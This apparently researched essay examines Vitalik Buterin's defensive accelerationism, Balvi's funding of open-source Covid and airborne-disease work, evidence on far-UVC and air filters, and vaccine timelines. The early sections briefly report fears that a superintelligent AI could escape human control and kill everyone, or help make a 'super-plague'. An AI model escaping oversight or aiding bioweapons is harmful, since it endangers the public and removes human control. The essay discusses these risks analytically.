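# Balvi and biodefense in Vitalik Buterin's essays on defensive accelerationism

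## What d/acc is and where Balvi appears in the essays

Defensive acceleration, usually written d/acc, is the view that inventors and funders should speed up tools that protect people, provided those tools don't give more power to a government, a company or any other central authority. Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, named it in *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay published on his website in November of that year, and returned to it about a year later in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). Defense against disease is one of the main fields, and Buterin also spends money on it. In 2022 he co-founded Balvi, a fund that pays for open-source work against Covid and other airborne diseases, and in the 2023 essay he presents its projects as work already under way.

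### The dispute of 2023

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto", which called for faster technology and freer markets and rejected caution as an ideology of stagnation. Its themes overlapped with those of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement whose followers want the benefits of technological progress sooner. People who work on AI safety were on the other side of the debate, and many of them fear that a machine much more capable than humans could escape human control and kill everyone. Buterin saw the same dispute in the failed attempt that November by the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman.

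Buterin agrees with parts of both the accelerationist and AI safety positions. Like the accelerationists, he thinks the benefits of technology far outweigh the harms and that delay leads to deaths, citing the slow approval of Covid tests, Covid vaccines and malaria vaccines. Like the safety camp, he regards AI as a new kind of mind and takes the risk of extinction seriously. But he rejects the usual remedy. Too many plans to save the world, he wrote, give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hope for the best. He had run nine small polls across several platforms, and in all nine a majority preferred a ten-year delay of advanced AI to a monopoly over it, whether by a company, a government or an international body. Small polls of people who chose to answer can't tell us much about the public, but these do show that d/acc starts from a fear of concentrated power.

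In the 2025 essay, Buterin expands d/acc as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" comes from differential technology development, the principle that society should advance protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. It is an older idea in effective altruism, the movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Buterin credits a 2022 exposition by Oxford researchers and describes d/acc as a re-branding of their principle with more weight on liberal and democratic values. Because of that added weight, a state laboratory that develops an excellent vaccine but keeps the recipe secret has done differential technology development but not d/acc.

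Buterin sorts technologies by their offense-defense balance, meaning whether they make it easier to cause harm or to protect against it. He admits that the sorting is rough. Nuclear weapons favor attack while nuclear power favors neither side, and a technology's role can change over time. He argues that "freedom" and "equality" also have unclear boundaries, yet people still find those concepts useful. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the offense-defense distinction is harder to apply in biology than in most fields, because much of the skill needed to study a pathogen can be used for attack or defense.

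### Four fields of defense

Buterin divides defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits. He then subdivides the world of atoms by size and the world of bits by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is.

| Field | What it protects against | Some of Buterin's examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Macro physical defense | War, and the collapse of supply chains that follows it | Infrastructure that works without long supply chains; satellite internet in Ukraine |
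| Micro physical defense, or bio | Viruses and other pathogens | Vaccines, cleaner air, early detection of outbreaks |
| Cyber defense | Attackers everyone recognizes, such as a thief who empties a digital wallet | Hardened operating systems; zero-knowledge proofs, which let a person prove one fact and reveal nothing else |
| Info defense | Scams and falsehoods, where people may dispute who is at fault | Prediction markets; Community Notes, which adds notes to posts when users of opposed politics both approve of them |

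Buterin links these fields through the claim that free government survives more easily where defense is easy. His favorite example is Switzerland, which gives its cantons great power and settles major questions by referendum. Its mountains make it hard to invade. The stateless peoples of Zomia, in the highlands of Southeast Asia, also kept their independence behind mountains. Where attack is easy, as on the open Eurasian steppe, he expects a period of war and then rule by whoever is strongest.

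Historical cases picked to fit a thesis are weak evidence for it, and the essay does not compare countries systematically. But Buterin has a second argument that works better for disease. He argues that groups are bad at deciding together whom to punish. He learned this while advising Gitcoin Grants, which lets a community divide money among projects, when he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding and many of them hated the idea. Decisions about punishment therefore tend to end up with a mob or a central board. A good defensive tool reduces the number of such decisions. If a society can make vaccines quickly, he writes, it has less reason to go after people for being superspreaders. He hopes that public health can work through infrastructure, without mandates.

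*d/acc: one year later* explains the same idea by describing what happens when someone drops one of its parts. Without the defensive part, d/acc becomes a decentralized e/acc. Buterin grants that this might stop any single faction from ruling the world, but where attack is easy, he expects either a catastrophe or a protector who takes charge permanently.

Pursuing defense and acceleration without decentralization requires trusting a central authority, which may itself be the source of the danger. Buterin's examples are all from Covid. Government-funded research may have started the pandemic (its origin is still disputed), the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and compulsory distancing and vaccination led to a political backlash. He considers secrecy in biotechnology a milder form of the same problem, which helps explain why he cares so much about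 open-source vaccines.

The remaining option is defense and decentralization without acceleration, which means slowing down. Buterin objects that this would give up enormous benefits and let anyone who cheats get ahead. He concedes that restraint can work for a time, as nuclear non-proliferation has so far.

Buterin said the most compelling criticism of his first essay came from AI safety researchers. They argued that if superintelligent AI is a few years away, building good technologies won't be enough, and someone must also slow down the bad ones. By 2025 he had moved somewhat closer to their view. He supported legal liability for harm done with AI and, if that proved too weak, a mechanism able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. He regards both as stopgaps that allow more time to build defenses, including biodefense against a "super-plague" made by an AI.

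### Where Balvi's money came from

Balvi exists because of a marketing stunt by the anonymous creator of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke about a dog. The creator sent Buterin half of the supply, some 500 trillion coins, assuming he would leave them alone. U.Today's *Shiba Inu Dev Corrects Vitalik Buterin on SHIB Donations* (2025) reports that in May 2021 Buterin destroyed 410 trillion of them, then priced at about $6.7 billion, and gave around $1 billion worth to CryptoRelief. Sandeep Nailwal, a co-founder of the Polygon blockchain, had started that fund a month earlier to help India through its second wave of Covid. A spokesperson told Fortune (2021) that the fund planned to spend all of the money on Covid relief.

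These billions are book values, calculated by multiplying the latest price by the number of coins. A large sale would have pushed the price down. Buterin also gave some of the coins to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks. He expected it to raise no more than $10–25 million from them, but it raised roughly $500 million, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s AI Strategy* (2026).

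In early 2022 CryptoRelief sent $100 million back to Buterin, which U.Today attributes to regulatory uncertainty in India. NDTV reported that Buterin announced he had co-founded Balvi to spend the money on "higher-risk, higher-reward" Covid projects worldwide. In June 2023 Nailwal's fund granted another $90 million for research that Buterin would choose, according to Blockworks' *Buterin, Nailwal double down on funding Covid-19 research*. That brought the total from CryptoRelief to about $190 million.

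Balvi "has insisted that projects it funds must be open source", Buterin wrote in *My techno-optimism*, so that others can inspect, copy and change the results. The terms for the 2023 money sound softer. In The Defiant's *Vitalik and CryptoRelief Mobilize $100M To Combat Future Pandemics*, he said that CryptoRelief would insist on openness for as much of the research as is viable. That wording leaves room for a company that needs to keep some of its work private to survive, a problem that a funder of drug and vaccine developers will meet often. A small software project can easily follow the open-source rule. BetaKit's *Vitalik Buterin fund gives financial booster shot to doctor’s startup* describes one grantee, a startup with a map of well-ventilated public places, whose team planned to use Balvi's support to make the map open source.

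### What Balvi paid for, and how much of it is on record

A typical early grant gave the University of New South Wales in Sydney $4 million for EPIWATCH, a system that searches public information, such as news reports and social media posts, for early signs of an epidemic. Buterin calls this information "open-source data", meaning data anyone can read rather than published program code. EPIWATCH fits d/acc well on paper because it can warn of an outbreak without waiting for a government to announce one, and it's hard to see how an attacker could do much harm with it.

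Other amounts appear in announcements and press reports. Buterin named the first round of recipients in May 2022, and BlockTempo (2022) calculated that their grants totaled more than $6.5 million, including $2.5 million for the vaccine project RaDVaC and $3 million for patient-led research on Long Covid. Later that year, about $15 million went to the Long Covid Research Initiative, a remote collaboration of scientists. In March 2023, Buterin directed another $15 million to the University of California San Diego for an institute on airborne disease. Knight Lab's *UC San Diego Receives $15M Cryptocurrency Donation* (2023) calls it the largest cryptocurrency gift for research on airborne pathogens. CAICE, the university's center for aerosol chemistry, named Kim Prather, an atmospheric chemist, and Rommie Amaro, a computational chemist, as co-directors.

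If the San Diego gift counts as Balvi's, these sums and the EPIWATCH grant come to a little over $40 million, or about a fifth of the $190 million. The publicly documented share is higher, since other grantees have also announced funding, but there seems to be no complete public list of grants with amounts and results. Buterin did publish the blockchain address that held the fund's money, so anyone can see the amount and receiving address of each payment, but not what the money achieved. This is a real gap for a fund built on openness, because its openness rule applies much more strictly to the grantees' work than to the fund's own accounts.

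Buterin has since set up another charity, Kanro. Grant (2026), in *Why Is Vitalik Buterin Selling ETH?*, describes it as a biotech fund meant to combat existential risks and pay for open-source biomedical research, a wider remit than Balvi's. Its money also comes from different sources. In January 2025 Buterin sold joke coins that strangers had sent him and gave Kanro the $2.5 million proceeds. In February 2026 he added $500,000 from his own ether, Ethereum's currency. Between those dates Changpeng Zhao, the former head of the exchange Binance, disclosed that he had privately given $10 million to Buterin's biotech work some months earlier. Hassan, in *CZ’s $10M BNB Gift Turbo-Charges Vitalik’s Biotech Push*, says that this money supports research through Kanro.

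The known contributions are therefore around $13 million, far below what Balvi received. The two funds share a founder and an outlook, but Grant does not say whether Kanro took over Balvi's grants or runs beside them. Adding up their budgets as if they were one organization would be a mistake.

Buterin has set aside larger sums for open technology in general. In January 2026 he withdrew 16,384 ether, then worth about $45 million, to spend over several years on open and verifiable software and hardware, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin ETH sales hit $35 million, exceeding planned 16,384 ETH allocation* (2026). The areas to be funded include biotech, finance, communication, governance and operating systems. MEXC puts his allocation to d/acc goals at around $40 million, a large part of it for secure hardware. Neither figure should be counted as biodefense spending.

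### Biodefense in the 2023 essay

Buterin gives four reasons to expect more pandemics. Airborne viruses spread more easily as cities grow denser, and growing air travel carries them around the world faster. Farm animals have long been a source of human disease (measles probably came from a cow virus), and factory farms now breed new strains of influenza. Bioengineering makes it easier to create dangerous pathogens by accident or on purpose, and an attacker who releases one may never be identified. Most of his case does not depend on anyone building a biological weapon.

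Then he turns to what Balvi has funded. The essay lists nine kinds of project:

- research on far-UVC, a band of ultraviolet light that inactivates airborne microbes and that scientists are studying for use in occupied rooms
- air filters and air monitoring in India, Sri Lanka, the United States and elsewhere
- cheap equipment that lets people test air quality for themselves
- research on the causes and treatment of Long Covid
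- vaccines, with RaDVaC and the Indian company PopVax as examples, and research on vaccine injuries
- new medical tools that don't need to enter the body
- early detection of epidemics, where EPIWATCH belongs
- tests for infection, including very cheap molecular ones
- masks good enough for biosafety work, for when other measures fail

The portfolio is broad and includes work other than defense against the next pandemic, such as long Covid research, which mainly helps people who are already ill. The list gives no amounts, dates or results, only links to two updates, so readers can learn from it what Balvi chose to support but not whether any of it worked.

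Buterin describes what success would look like. Within a month of a pandemic's start, an automatic system would have detected it, and people everywhere could get an open-source vaccine, made locally and taken as a nasal spray or mist. Meanwhile, cleaner air would slow the spread and stop many outbreaks early. He thinks "a medium amount of funding" could achieve this, but he gives no figure or supporting estimate.

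When the 2023 money was announced, The Defiant quoted Buterin as saying that we can stop airborne pathogens with clean air the same way that people stopped cholera with clean water. The comparison suits prevention, since people benefit from clean tap water without changing their behavior, but it is awkward for decentralization. Cities cleaned their water with large public works, run by authorities with the power to tax and dig. A metropolitan board built London's sewers, for example. Buterin accepts some government intervention elsewhere in the essay, but he never explains who would require the owner of a school or an office to clean its air.

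### The outbreak of 2042

The 2025 essay says much less about Balvi and makes its case for biodefense through a story set in 2042, when a new virus may have reached the reader's city. Wastewater monitoring and analysis of social media caught the last two threats early, and neither became a pandemic. This time, prediction markets show a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases.

Scientists sequenced the virus yesterday. A software update already lets your pocket air tester detect it from a single breath or 15 minutes of indoor air. Instructions for making a vaccine with equipment found in any modern medical facility should follow within weeks. Most people do nothing, because filters and ventilation protect them. You have an immune condition, so your AI assistant uses readings from thousands of other people's devices to steer you to the safest restaurants, while cryptography keeps those people's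 data private. Two months later the outbreak is over, because the air was filtered and about 60% of people wore a mask when their tester beeped and stayed home when they tested positive.

Whether these measures would stop the outbreak depends partly on the virus's R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak shrinks once the actual number drops below 1. If the careful 60% never catch or pass on the virus, which is a generous assumption, and people mix at random, each infected person can infect only the other 40%. This multiplies transmission by 0.4, so clean air would have to bring the number below 2.5 on its own for the combined measures to bring it below 1. Filters and ventilation would need to halve transmission across the whole population if R0 were 5, and cut it by three quarters if R0 were 10. The required reduction is larger in practice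 because masks leak and people who stay home infect their families. Buterin gives no R0 for his virus, writing only that it might have been "five times worse than Covid", which could mean deadlier, more contagious or both.

A vaccine within a month was central to the 2023 vision, but the vaccine has no stated part in the ending of the 2025 story, which relies almost entirely on measures involving air. Those measures have also changed. Buterin now writes of filtering, ventilation and testers, and the 2025 essay does not mention far-UVC, which was first on the 2023 list. The story is useful as a specification of which devices would have to exist, how fast they would have to respond and how many people would have to use them, but it is not evidence that the plan would succeed.

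### Do the essays call Balvi d/acc?

Buterin's essays associate Balvi with d/acc but don't explicitly call it an example. He names Balvi four times in *My techno-optimism*, once when he thanks its volunteers for comments and three times in the passage on biodefense. That passage is part of his account of d/acc, and he introduces Balvi there as an organization that has been "very active" in the area, so a reader will naturally take the fund as an example. But he uses the phrase "an excellent example of d/acc principles" for cryptographic tools for privacy and identity. He mentions Balvi twice in *d/acc: one year later*, once to thank its volunteers and once to say that several of its grantees, which he doesn't name, are building successful businesses on open source. He also cites progress on open-source vaccines and indoor air as signs that d/acc work is producing results, but doesn't credit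 Balvi for it there.

Buterin applied the d/acc label explicitly only later. In March 2026, PopVax finished manufacturing a batch of its Covid vaccine for clinical trials, and he praised the company on X as an example of d/acc, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs PopVax’s Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push*, which paraphrases his post. That same month, in his statement on the Future of Life Institute, he named air filtration and early pandemic detection among d/acc's priorities and contrasted them with the institute's political campaigning, as MEXC reports. Balvi announced its first grants in May 2022, eighteen months before Buterin published the word d/acc. He chose those projects to fight Covid, and d/acc became the rationale for them only later.

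## Cleaner indoor air: far-UVC, filters and monitoring

Buterin bases his case for cleaner indoor air on the history of water. In *My techno-optimism*, he credits nineteenth-century water engineers with defeating cholera and says they inspired Balvi's choice of projects. He hopes cleaner air would likewise spare governments "the sledgehammer of social compulsion", by which he means mandates.

A city can clean its water at a few plants and pipe it everywhere, but every room has its own air, so each school and restaurant needs its own equipment and someone to buy and maintain it. Intercept's *Ending respiratory infections*, the launch announcement of a $500 million philanthropic fund, also compares air with water but differs from Buterin on compulsion. The fund expects widespread use to come from policies that require air cleaning in places where infections spread easily. These rules would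 still be mandates, though Buterin might accept them because they would bind owners and not occupants.

### How the tools work

A filter is the simplest tool. A fan pulls room air through a dense mat of fibers, which traps airborne particles and any virus they carry. The best-known type is the high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filter. A portable unit typically supplies 200 to 500 cubic meters of clean air an hour (Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues, 2022, *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*). It works only while the fan is running, and fans make noise.

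Ultraviolet light inactivates airborne microbes without removing the particles that carry them. Conventional germicidal lamps emit at 254 nanometers, a wavelength that can cause cancer and cataracts, so installers enclose them or aim them across the room above people's heads. Far-UVC lamps, usually at 222 nanometers, can shine directly on people. As Welch and colleagues explained in *Far-UVC light* (2018), biological material absorbs this light so strongly that it can't get through the outermost layer of the skin or the layer of tears over the eye. Microbes are much smaller than human cells, so the light does reach their insides. *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus* (Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a virus's proteins absorb most of the energy and pass it to the genetic material beside them.

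Sensors show where the air is bad. Cheap ones measure carbon dioxide, which people breathe out, so a high reading means that a room holds a lot of air that people have already breathed. The reading can mislead in a room with good filters or lamps, because neither removes carbon dioxide. A sensor for the pathogens themselves would be better, and engineers are getting closer to one. In *Buildings May Soon Have ‘Immune Systems’ That Fight Airborne Disease*, Zimmer (2026) describes watching a prototype built by Linsey Marr, an environmental engineer, detect 843 picograms of a dust-mite allergen per cubic meter of air. The measurement used to take two days and now takes almost no time. But the prototype detected an allergen, not a virus, and it is still far from the pocket tester in Buterin's story of 2042.

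Filters and lamps fit Buterin's idea of a defensive technology well. A filter traps particles regardless of which virus they carry, so it works on new pathogens too. *Inactivation Rates for Airborne Human Coronavirus* makes the same point about ultraviolet light and adds that the light, unlike masks and vaccines, requires no active decisions by the public. An attacker gains almost nothing by buying a lamp or a filter. Research on how microbes survive and travel in air fits less clearly, because it could also help someone spread a pathogen.

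### How much cleaner air lowers the risk

Engineers compare these tools by equivalent air changes per hour: how many room volumes of pathogen-free air ventilation, filters or ultraviolet light together supply in an hour. *Air Safety to Combat Global Catastrophic Biorisks* warns that this is an imperfect proxy for safety, partly because the link between the amount of a pathogen people inhale and their chance of infection is unclear. The Wells-Riley formula, a standard model of airborne infection, makes a simple assumption about that link:

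P = 1 − exp(−Iqpt/Q)

P is the chance that a person in the room becomes infected. I is the number of infectious people there, q is the number of "quanta" each of them breathes out per hour, p is the volume of air a person breathes per hour, t is the time in hours and Q is the volume of clean air supplied per hour. A quantum is the dose that gives a person who inhales it a 63% chance of infection.

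For example, a room of 150 cubic meters might hold one infectious person who gives off 10 quanta an hour. The others breathe 0.5 cubic meters an hour and stay for two hours, so each inhales one cubic meter. With one air change per hour, Q is 150 cubic meters an hour, the air holds 10/150 or 0.067 quanta per cubic meter, and each person's risk of infection is about 6.4%. With four air changes, Q is 600 and the risk drops to about 1.7%. Getting from one to four takes another 450 cubic meters of clean air an hour, which one large portable filter near full speed or three small ones can supply.

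Going from four air changes to forty would lower the risk again, to about 0.17%, but that is a drop of only 1.5 percentage points, compared with almost five for the increase from one to four. Very high rates help mainly against very contagious diseases. At 100 quanta an hour, the risk would be about 49% with one air change, 15% with four and 1.7% with forty. All of these figures assume that the air mixes perfectly, but two people talking face to face share air before any device can clean it.

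Treating only some rooms limits the benefit further. If 60% of all transmission happens in treated rooms and treatment cuts it fourfold there, 55% of the original transmission remains (40% from untreated rooms and 15% from treated ones), a reduction of only about 1.8-fold. Even perfectly clean air in the treated rooms would reduce total transmission by no more than 2.5-fold. Intercept aims for technologies that remove more than 75% of infectious particles and could reach over half of the indoor spaces that matter for transmission. If those spaces accounted for half of transmission, total transmission would drop by a factor of 1.6. Reaching even that many rooms is ambitious, because fire sprinklers, a much older safety device, are in about 40% of American commercial buildings, according to the fund.

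### Far-UVC in test rooms

Far-UVC works very well in laboratories and test rooms. Eadie and colleagues fixed five lamps to the ceiling of a 32-cubic-meter chamber at the University of Leeds, ventilated it at three air changes per hour and continuously sprayed in *Staphylococcus aureus*. This bacterium is harder to inactivate with far-UVC than influenza or human coronaviruses. At the highest setting, the lamps cut the number of live bacteria in the air by 98.4%. Achieving the same reduction with ventilation alone would take another 184 air changes per hour. At a much lower setting, the lamps cut the number by 92%, equivalent to adding 35 air changes per hour. A portable filter would provide the equivalent of 6 to 16 in that chamber.

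The two settings reflect a disagreement about safe exposure. An American body of industrial hygienists allows skin to receive 478 millijoules per square centimeter over eight hours, while the international guideline is 23, about a twentieth as much. The setting that produced the 98.4% result meets only the American limit. The setting that produced the 92% result is close to the international one. The dose directly under a lamp was slightly above that limit, but the average dose in the room was less than a fifth of that peak. When the team cut the intensity by another factor of ten, five lamps removed only 29% of the bacteria.

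Buonanno and colleagues moved the test to a room at Columbia University where staff were cleaning mouse cages. The used bedding releases large amounts of a mouse virus that is harmless to humans. Over four months the researchers switched four ceiling lamps on and off in alternate weeks and collected air samples. The lamps reduced infectious virus by 99.8% (95% confidence interval 98.2 to 99.9%).

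That range looks very precise for a comparison of 12 samples with 8, and it leaves out the largest uncertainty, how the air moved. If the air had mixed perfectly, the lamps would have been equivalent to 14,800 air changes per hour. The researchers thought the mixing was poor and lowered their estimate to between 1,480 and 2,960. Even the lower figure implies much more light than they measured in the room. They suspect that earlier bench tests underestimated how easily the light inactivates airborne viruses, but they haven't settled the question. The study is good evidence that far-UVC inactivates a lot of virus in a working room, though the exact number isn't reliable.

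### Trials that counted infections

The evidence that cleaning indoor air prevents illness is much weaker than the evidence that it removes microbes. Eadie and colleagues cite two encouraging older studies. In 1942, measles and mumps spread less among children in classrooms with conventional ultraviolet lamps near the ceiling. In a later experiment, similar lamps cut tuberculosis infections among guinea pigs from 35% to 9.5%. But the guinea pigs breathed air from a hospital ward, so the lamps could treat nearly all the air that might infect them, whereas people move between treated and untreated rooms.

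In July 2025, Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues published *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, a randomized trial of conventional ultraviolet units in four Australian care homes. They split each home into two zones, ran the units in one zone for six weeks, turned them off for two weeks and then switched zones. Over seven cycles, they counted an average of 3.81 respiratory infections per zone with the units on and 4.17 with them off. The ratio was 0.91, with a confidence interval of 0.77 to 1.09, so the true effect could be anything from a 23% reduction to a 9% increase.

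The team had designed the trial to detect a halving of infections, which was a lot to expect from units in corridors, lobbies and dining rooms but not in residents' bedrooms. An unplanned analysis found 12.2% fewer infections per week, which is plausible but weaker evidence than the main result. Facilities Dive quotes Michael Klompas, a medical researcher at Harvard, as concluding that the data so far "show a limited impact on preventing infections".

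None of these studies counted infections under far-UVC. A well-designed trial in Nova Scotia did. Researchers randomly assigned groups of 18 to 36 residents in three care homes to common areas with far-UVC lamps or matching placebo lights (Veeva, *Far UVC Light Devices in Long Term Care Facilities to Reduce Infections*). Research Nova Scotia (2023) put an extra $1.1 million into the work. The trial's registry entry lists it as completed, but its results don't seem to be public. Another Australian trial, of upper-room lamps against Covid in care homes, began in November 2024, and its organizers have extended it by a year, according to the Victorian Department of Health's *ELUCIDAR study* page.

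The largest trial of filters found no benefit. The University of Bristol's *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes*, from July 2026, reports on 91 English care homes with 1,158 participating residents. Researchers randomly chose 47 to receive HEPA units for one winter. Each home got up to five units for communal areas and one for each participant's bedroom, for up to 16 residents. Rates of respiratory infections, antibiotic prescriptions, hospitalizations and staff sick days were no lower than in the other 44 homes.

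How much air the units cleaned is in dispute. The university describes compliance as high, but CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* notes that the researchers acknowledged "low intervention adherence" in their paper and counted a home as compliant if its units ran 20% of the time. Staff mostly kept the units on the lowest setting because of the noise, and one resident kept switching off the nearest one to save electricity. Marr and Joseph Allen of Harvard independently estimated one or two air changes per hour, against the five that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends. Marr advises Intercept, which has a stake in the success of air cleaning, but the criticism is sound because the researchers never measured the air. Their trial shows that giving filters to busy care homes doesn't prevent infections, but it can't show what five air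 changes an hour would do.

It also counts against part of Buterin's argument. He wants protection that doesn't depend on people's behavior, but portable filters depend on it heavily. Ceiling lamps and filters inside ventilation ducts come closer to his ideal because they are silent or out of reach.

Smaller studies suggest that air cleaners may have a useful benefit, but the differences they found could be due to chance. *Air Purifiers and Acute Respiratory Infections in Residential Aged Care* covered 135 residents, of whom 25% had an infection with a filter in their room and 34% without one. *Air Cleaners and Respiratory Infections in Schools* recorded 13 absences for respiratory infection with air cleaners and 22 without, and estimated a relative risk of 0.73, with a range of 0.44 to 1.18.

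Filters clearly remove particles from classroom air. Simona, Bartell and Vieira (2025), in *Classroom air quality in a randomized crossover trial*, found 39.9% less fine particulate matter in Los Angeles classrooms with HEPA units than in those with ordinary filters. The effect of filters on viruses is less certain. *Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools* analyzed a randomized trial in 200 classrooms and found no overall reduction in airborne virus. HealthDay's *HEPA Purifiers Do Not Reduce Viral Exposures in Classrooms* reports an odds ratio of 0.50 for high exposure, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 3.25, which is too wide to support or contradict the headline. *Air purifiers in classrooms for infection control*, a Norwegian pilot study from 2026, counted only three randomized trials of air purifiers in schools, finished or under way.

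### Eyes, skin and ozone

Studies in animals and human volunteers have so far found no lasting harm to skin or eyes from far-UVC, provided the lamps have a filter that blocks their small output at longer, more dangerous wavelengths. The lamps are too new for these studies to cover decades of daily exposure. Buyers also have to trust that a cheap lamp contains the filter.

Ozone is the more immediate concern. Light at 222 nanometers splits oxygen molecules in the air, and the fragments form ozone, which irritates the lungs. Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, describe how the ozone then leads to fine particles forming indoors.

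Ventilation largely determines how serious this is. Buonanno and colleagues saw no change in ozone or particles in the mouse-cage room, but they expected none because fans replaced the air 36 times an hour. Hosseini Narouei's team ran its experiments in a small conference room with 1.3 air changes per hour, which is much closer to the rate in an ordinary office. Far-UVC helps most in poorly ventilated rooms, which are also where ozone builds up most easily. Longview Philanthropy has funded the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity to study eye safety and ozone. Possible remedies include ozone scrubbers and wall materials such as clay that absorb the gas, but sensors accurate enough to check whether they work are still too expensive for most buildings.

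### What Balvi paid for, and what others pay for

The $15 million gift to the University of California San Diego came through Balvi (Times of San Diego, 2023) and created the Meta-Institute for Airborne Disease in a Changing Climate, which also includes researchers elsewhere. The institute is to study how, when and where airborne pathogens spread and make its findings freely available, according to the University of Minnesota's *ME Professor Chris Hogan Part of $15M Donation for Research*. This is basic science and won't lead to filters or lamps in classrooms soon.

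Another Balvi gift is closer to practical use. Maryland Today's *Record-breaking $9.4M Crypto Gift to Fund Study of Air Disinfection* describes a University of Maryland program on germicidal ultraviolet light under Donald Milton, an expert on how respiratory viruses pass between people. Its plans include:

- adding ultraviolet light to a trial, financed mainly by the US National Institutes of Health, that tests with volunteers in a hotel whether respiratory viruses spread through the air
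- measuring the effect of lamps on transmission in a local restaurant chain
- training technicians to install and maintain the lamps
- studying what would make the public accept them

The restaurant study addresses the gap left by the care-home trials. The announcement refers to germicidal ultraviolet light in general, so it is unclear whether the gift funded the far-UVC research on Buterin's 2023 list. An outsider would have to search the funding notes of individual papers to learn what came of either university gift, or of the air projects in India and Sri Lanka on the same list.

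The two university gifts total $24.4 million, and other funders now spend far more. Zimmer reports that the US government is putting $150 million into technology for clean indoor air. Intercept, launched in June 2026, has $500 million to be split between air cleaning and drugs or vaccines that would protect against many respiratory viruses at once. For air cleaning, it wants evidence as strong as that from a late-stage drug trial. Its main backers include the payments company Stripe, the AI company Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Bill Gates. Its announcement doesn't mention Balvi or Buterin.

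Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, made smaller grants for far-UVC. In February 2023 it gave $165,000 for experts to meet and draw up a research agenda, and it also gave $400,000 to Convergent Research for several biosecurity projects, including far-UVC. Longterm Wiki's *University of Pretoria — Far-UVC Study* records a 2025 grant of $754,525 to measure how much far-UVC it takes to stop tuberculosis from spreading from patients to guinea pigs. Balvi made its San Diego gift three years before Intercept, when private money for this field was scarce, but other funders will mostly pay for the large trials now expected.

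## Open-source vaccines: RaDVaC and PopVax

Clean air can slow an outbreak but won't prevent every infection, so Buterin also wants vaccines much sooner than anyone has ever produced them. His 2023 target is a vaccine within a month of a pandemic's start, made locally, open to outside checks and taken without needles. In the 2025 essay, he sets a lower target, in which only the instructions for making the vaccine are available within weeks, and he doesn't say when anyone would get a dose.

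### How much time openness could save

A Covid vaccine was in emergency use a record 326 days after the virus was identified, according to *Developing pandemic-busting vaccines in 100 days* by CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines. The previous record, for mumps, was almost five years.

Designing the mRNA vaccines, which give human cells instructions for making a piece of the virus, took very little of the 326 days. ThePrint quotes Soham Sankaran, the founder of PopVax, as saying that scientists designed them in three days and began trials in less than two months. About 265 days, or four fifths of the total, came after the first volunteers got their injections. Manufacturing a first batch can also be quick. Sankaran (2026) writes in *PopVax Goes Clinical* that his company's whole production process takes one week.

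| Step | What limits its speed | Does openness help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting and sequencing the virus | Whether anyone is looking in the right place | Yes: designers everywhere can start once a laboratory posts the sequence |
| Design | Very little, if the virus resembles a known one | Somewhat: a published design gives others a starting point |
| Manufacture | Equipment, ingredients and trained staff | Yes, where those already exist |
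| Clinical trials | Time for immunity to develop and for volunteers to meet the virus | Hardly |
| Approval | The evidence regulators want, and the inspection of each factory | Somewhat: outside scientists can check the data earlier |
| Delivery | Refrigeration, staff and people's willingness | Somewhat, if local production shortens the journey |

Trials are the main obstacle to Buterin's one-month timeline. Immunity takes a couple of weeks to develop, rare side effects show up only among thousands of people, and researchers can't measure protection until enough volunteers have caught the disease. Publishing a vaccine's recipe doesn't remove these delays. CEPI thinks that matching the best time achieved at each stage would save at least two months, which could still leave nearly nine. Its 100-day goal, more than three times as long as Buterin's, also requires "rethinking how we establish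 safety and efficacy" in emergencies. In Discover Magazine's *A New Vaccine Platform Could Cut Development Timelines From Months to Weeks*, the researcher Steven Zeichner estimates that his team could have a new vaccine ready for testing, though not for use, in three weeks.

A month is realistic only if regulators accept evidence from earlier vaccines of the same type, as they already do when flu vaccines change strain each year. Openness might save the most time by helping to build that evidence. If many groups shared one platform (the reusable part of a vaccine, into which designers insert a new sequence), each trial would add to the safety record for the next one. But the platform has to be proven in large trials before the pandemic starts, and neither of the vaccine developers that Buterin names has proven one this way.

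### RaDVaC: a published recipe without a trial

The biologist Preston Estep and several colleagues founded the Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative, or RaDVaC, in March 2020. They thought that even emergency authorization would take too long, according to EncycloSearch's *Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative*. By that autumn they had published a 59-page report online explaining the rationale and protocol for a Covid vaccine. The Harvard Crimson's *The Fringes of the Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) describes the report's signatories as five people with Harvard affiliations and 34 who stayed anonymous. They did not guarantee that the vaccine was safe or effective.

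RaDVaC's early vaccines carry peptides, short pieces of viral protein, inside self-assembling nanoparticles. The group chose ingredients that are cheap, easy to buy and safe to handle without a special laboratory. In theory, this is very close to what Buterin asks for.

The evidence that RaDVaC's vaccine works is very thin. Estep and other members took it themselves, and by late 2020 he may have had nine or more doses, according to BINJ's *Greater Boston's murky world of open-source COVID-19 vaccine research*. Self-experiments have no comparison group, so they can't show whether the vaccine protects people, and a few volunteers can reveal only common side effects. There doesn't seem to be a published controlled trial of any RaDVaC vaccine.

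A lack of money was part of the problem. The group estimated that a small but adequate trial in the Bahamas would cost around $10 million, four times the $2.5 million Balvi gave it in 2022.

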